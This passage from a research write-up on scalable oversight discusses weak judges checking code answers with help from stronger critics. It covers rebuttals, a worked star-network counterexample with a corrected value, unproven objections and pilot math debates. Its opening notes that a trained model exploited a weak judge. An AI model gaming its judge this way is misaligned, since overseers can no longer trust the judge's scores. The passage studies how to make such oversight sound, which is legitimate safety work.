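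The model exploited an even weaker judge faster, but adding a rebuttal compensated for this. The rebuttal therefore helped during training, although Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from it when judging finished answers.

### Objections that a weak judge can check

A weak judge can use a stronger critic's work when checking an objection takes less skill than finding it. For example, tracing a program on a three-node tree is easier than noticing that the program's bound is wrong. The judge still has to do the tracing, and one of Arcadia Alignment's examples shows what can happen when it does not.

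A program used a formula to predict how many random moves it takes, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For a centre with two outer points, the formula gives 6. One critique calculated 6 as well, found no fault, and left the solution with a score of 0.59. Another gave the correct value as 4, and the score fell to 0. Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample, but the correct value is 5. The first move reaches one outer point and the second returns to the centre. From there, the expected number of moves E to reach the other point satisfies

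E = ½ × 1 + ½ × (2 + E)

so E = 3 and the total is 5. The judge was right to reject the formula, but the figure that persuaded it was wrong. It had to answer with a single word, so it had no room to do the calculation. A similar slip could persuade it to reject a correct program. Letting the judge reason first changed the overall results on LiveCodeBench little, apart from raising accuracy when there was no critic.

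Sometimes the critic raises a valid concern but doesn't prove it. In another LiveCodeBench example, a program used a search method that works only if costs fall and then rise. The critic objected that rounding could break this pattern, but even the strongest critique gave no input on which the program failed. Without such an input, the judge has to work out for itself whether the problem makes the program fail, or trust the critic.

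An objection can also be valid but irrelevant to what the judge has to decide. In pilot debates on mathematics, Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached correct final answers through nonsensical steps. A critic can prove that such a step is wrong, but a judge that then rejects the correct final answer makes an error. Elasky and colleagues suggest grading the steps against a rubric, so that each objection bears directly on a point in the grade.

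None of these experiments covers cases where no test can quickly settle a critic's claim, such as the claim that a research proposal or long plan rests on a hidden false assumption. Elasky and colleagues recommend first labelling a small sample of the intended task to see whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. During training, a developer would have to repeat this check on the current policy's answers, because a judge that can check an early policy's simple errors may be unable to follow an objection to a later policy's subtler ones.
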